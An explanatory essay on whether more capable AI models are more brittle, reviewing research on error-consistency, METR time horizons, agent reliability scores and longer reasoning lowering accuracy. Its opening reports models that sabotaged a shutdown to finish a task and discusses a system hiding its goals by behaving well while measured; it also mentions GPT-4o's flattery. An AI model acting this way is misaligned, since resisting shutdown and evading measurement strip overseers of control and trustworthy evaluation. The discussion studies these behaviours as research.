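Graham and colleagues add that a consistent model may give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They cite experiments in which models told to allow a shutdown often sabotaged it to finish their task. Most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. Ambiguity might also explain why Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, an example that Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance.

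Tests of this kind would also fail to detect a system that hides its goals. In the reply, the researcher counts such a system as a case of high bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM worries that it would behave well while anyone was measuring it. Both points can be right, but a test would record no systematic error if the system behaved well during it.

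David Johnston, a commenter whose objections led RobertM to correct part of the post, gives the best argument for some connection. A very capable system with a stable wrong goal would know which actions served that goal and would usually take them, so its failures should be consistent. Random failures are some evidence that a model is not such a system. Johnston calls this evidence extremely weak, which seems right for models that answered science questions in 2025.

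The choice of tasks weakens it further. Hägele and colleagues believe none of their tasks had a meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a gap exists, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because variance and the rest of the bias should both shrink toward zero. GPT-4o's flattery was a failure of this kind, and it went in the same direction across millions of conversations.

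They also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because systems that steadily pursue one goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. RobertM replies, quoting an answer he got from Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training doesn't pick systems at random. The researcher agrees and says this is the point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. But if the argument applies equally to every property, it is no reason to think models will learn the right goal before they learn to pursue a goal consistently.

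Finally, the researcher argues that extrapolating from small systems is reasonable because trends in model error often continue over large increases in scale. This argument applies better to reasoning length than to model size, because the trend with size differs between easy and hard questions and between model families.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. They agreed that the blog post overstated what the results imply for alignment, apologised for writing it hastily and revised it. The post now describes the relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They also replaced "incoherence" in the paper with "error-incoherence", though the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the original abstract. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

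### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of longer and shorter reasoning on models released in 2026. Graham and colleagues tested newer models, but for a different kind of inconsistency. They wrote 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the replies into positions that contradicted one another.

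The 16 ordinary chat models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. All 20 replies to a question were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. By contrast, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Mixing harmless examples into the training data prevented this inconsistency in two other fine-tuned models, which had learned politically slanted answers about economics.

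These results suggest that current chat models rarely contradict themselves on simple questions that matter. They are not a test of the claim about long reasoning, because the questions were short and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low. Developers also train models to answer many such questions in a fixed way, so the models may be less consistent on questions they weren't trained to answer.

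## Whether more capable models are more brittle

Current chat models rarely contradict themselves on short, simple questions, but people use the most capable models for work that is neither short nor simple. This is the starting point of an argument that capability brings brittleness:

1. People give more capable models harder and longer tasks.
2. Failures on such tasks are less predictable.
3. Developers make models more capable partly by training them for longer, and longer training makes models more sensitive to change.
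4. So more capable models are more brittle.

Each premise is partly true, but the meanings of "capable" and "brittle" shift during the argument, which works only for some pairs of meanings. "Capable" can mean larger, newer or higher-scoring, and "brittle" can mean inconsistent from one attempt to the next, hard for users to predict, worse when reasoning for longer, or easily damaged by retraining.

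### The same success rate on longer tasks

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99, and people give it tasks of 100 steps. Its successor gets each step right with probability 0.999, so people trust it with tasks of 1,000 steps. If every step has to succeed, the chances of finishing a task are:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
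| 0.999 | 90% | 37% |

When users switch to the new model and to longer tasks at the same time, their success rate stays at 37%, even though the new model makes a tenth as many errors per step. Their success rate would have risen to 90% if they had kept their old tasks.

Users may even feel that the new model is worse, because each failure wastes more work. In runs that fail, the first mistake comes at step 42 on average with the old model and at step 418 with the new one. If nobody notices the mistake until the end, the failed run wastes 1,000 steps instead of 100.

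A fair comparison has to give both models the same work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones over those months would have seen a rise from 23% to 35%, about half the gain on tasks of either length.

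The company reported these figures about its own agents, and the tasks of a given length may have changed as researchers learned which tasks suit an agent. Length also predicted success poorly. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching one.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives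 horizons for 80% success:

| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Newer | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

The two rows are not directly comparable, and METR (2026) acknowledges that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Still, the 80% horizon in the second row is about seven times as long as in the first, which is hard to attribute to the new tasks alone. Models can now do longer tasks at the same level of reliability, so the increase in length did not simply come from accepting more failures.

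The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons gives the brittleness argument more support. If an agent had a constant chance of failure per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure is 27. According to METR's curve, the model would complete half of the tasks that take a person about five hours, yet fail one in five of those that take 27 minutes.

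Tasks of equal length evidently differ widely in how well they suit a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures were therefore probably on tasks it always failed, where a second attempt would not have helped. A user who knew only the length of a task could not have predicted which tasks these would be.

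Part of the gap may come from the curve itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. If a model's success rate is close to 80% throughout that range, a tiny change in ability can move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to nearly 30, so a figure of 27 minutes is less exact than it looks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in step with the logarithm of time. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, which makes the rise to 3 h 06 min more impressive.

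Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it introduced the newer task set, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

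The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that software can score all of them automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Brittle agents do best when mistakes have few consequences. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the real research tasks agents complete 80% of the time are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly from June to October. This is a good reason not to use METR's task lengths to predict what agents can do in an office, though even slow growth at a fixed success rate is an improvement.

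Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for an agent that works without supervision. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, which is plausible but untested.

### Wrong answers instead of no answer

People can work around a model's failures if it fails only on hard questions, or if it admits that it can't answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether failures become easier to work around as developers enlarge models and fine-tune them to follow instructions. It compared several families of models on three measures: whether the questions people find hard are the ones models get wrong, how often models avoid a question,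 and how much rewording a question changes the result.

The models did better on questions that people found easy. But even the largest and most heavily fine-tuned models made mistakes on easy questions, so no level of difficulty was safe to leave unchecked. Earlier models often avoided questions, while later ones were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. Rewording the questions generally affected the later models less, so by that measure they were less brittle.

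A model can become more accurate and more misleading at the same time. In a made-up example, an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong. Its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Someone who believes every answer now believes 35 false things instead of 10, and the chance that an answer is right has fallen from 80% to 63%. Someone who can easily check answers is better off with the successor.

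The study's central point is that larger models still had no range of easy questions on which users could trust their answers. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who was not involved, told Science Media Centre Spain that larger models did better on difficult tasks but became "less reliable" on simpler ones. His wording could suggest that they got more of the easy questions wrong than smaller models did, which is a different claim.

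In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert argues that general-purpose AI needs a fundamental change in design, and that users can't be relied on to correct its errors because they trust models too much and overlook wrong answers. The study can't establish this conclusion for current systems. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those anecdotes show that the faults persisted into late 2024, but not how common they were.

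How often a model declines to answer also depends on what its developer rewards. If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", guessing can only help the model's score. With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing could also lower the score, whatever the model's size.

### Reliability and accuracy in agents

More recent evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA and handled 26 airline customer-service cases from a benchmark called τ-bench. (The researchers left out another 24 cases because earlier work had found errors in them.)

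Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded.

To score consistency, they take the share p of attempts in which an agent solves a task and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

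then average over the tasks. Suppose that two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. One always solves the same three tasks out of five and never solves the other two, which gives a consistency of 1. The other solves every task in three attempts out of five, for a consistency of 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, and it lagged well behind accuracy. The components moved differently, and size and release date did not always have the same effect:

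| Measure | Larger models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Often no better, or worse | Little improvement |
| Tolerance of rewording, tool faults and new formats | Generally better | Modest gains with rewording; most models were already near the maximum on the rest |
| Match between stated confidence and success rate | Generally better | Noticeably better |
| Compliance with safety rules | Generally better | Markedly fewer violations |

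The table does not show how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right has accurate confidence on average, but that confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. This separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Agents therefore still make confident errors, though their confidence is now more accurate on average.

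Progress has also been uneven in other tests. In a retest of 50 published findings, newer models no longer showed many of the failures of capability but still showed most of the biases of judgement. Newer models have also improved modestly on tasks that users reveal one message at a time.

Inconsistency in larger models is the table's clearest support for the brittleness argument. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their attempts vary more. But the consistency formula may explain some of the result. An agent that never solves a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1 on it. A larger model that solves the same task in two attempts out of five scores only 0.04, although it performs better. Comparing models only on tasks that both solve at least sometimes would reduce this problem.

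The scale also makes overall progress look slow. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum in most models, and together they make up two ninths of the overall score. Another third of the score is based on how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. An agent that claims 50% confidence on every task gets 0.75 on this measure, even if it can't tell which tasks it will get right. A rise of 0.1 in the overall score is therefore not comparable with a 10-point rise in accuracy. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is still useful, but the size of the lag depends on how the score is calculated.

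Rabanser and colleagues also used GAIA's three difficulty levels to see how reliability changes on harder tasks. The agents' confidence became modestly less informative, and in most models the cost of a run became more variable. Outcome consistency improved with difficulty for some models and worsened for others, while sensitivity to rewording and faults did not vary systematically with difficulty. The premise that failures become less predictable on harder tasks therefore holds for only some kinds of prediction.

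One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Both points are right. On any fixed task, consistency has to rise once a model succeeds most of the time, but people keep moving on to tasks where it still often fails.

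How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, which is fine if a person picks the good result. It has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times, which is poor for an agent that issues refunds by itself.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers also let models reason for longer before they answer, which usually helps. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning might make the answers worse. In the simplest, you have an apple and an orange, and the model has to say how many fruits you have. The prompt also includes one to five distracting statements, about probabilities for example, but the answer is always two.

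In one set of tests, they varied the length of reasoning by asking the model for a particular amount. In the other, they let the model choose, took five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect on the fruit questions with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the distractors were Python code. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable on the first version, perhaps because it reasoned less, and it improved on the Python version when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

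DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop: with five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. This drop appeared only when the model chose the length itself. Confusion may lengthen reasoning, so Opus 4's decline under requested budgets is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

The models' written reasoning suggests how the distractors misled them. They tended to notice the distractors, consider the simple answer, and then return to the distractors, as if everything in the prompt had to be relevant. This habit helps with exam problems, where every number usually matters.

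When predicting students' grades, several models shifted from relying on sensible assumptions to relying on plausible but misleading factors as they reasoned longer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, some models, including Opus 4, did better when asked to reason more. But when models set their own reasoning length, their longer answers were generally less accurate.

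Gema and colleagues selected tasks on which longer reasoning makes models do worse, so their results don't show how often users would encounter this effect. Longer reasoning did no such harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks. It also did little harm on an older collection of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so a weakness that grows with a model's size doesn't necessarily grow with the length of its reasoning.

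Training can also change how longer reasoning affects performance. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning made an audio model's performance collapse before training and brought no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35–40 tokens of reasoning. This is a different kind of model, but the result is evidence against the idea that harm from longer reasoning is an unavoidable consequence of capability.

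### Sensitivity to retraining

The premise that longer training makes models more fragile is based on the overtraining experiments. Most of the models in those experiments were small, and the learning-rate schedule caused part of the fragility.

Those experiments changed the models' weights, which ordinary use doesn't do, so fragile weights can't explain why an agent fails when a user rewords a question. Fragile weights matter to a developer who wants to adapt the model or store it at lower precision.

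Even for that developer, the effect depends on how the model became more capable. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula for rounding, training a model on ten times as much text makes it more fragile, but also making the model ten times as large should roughly cancel the increase.
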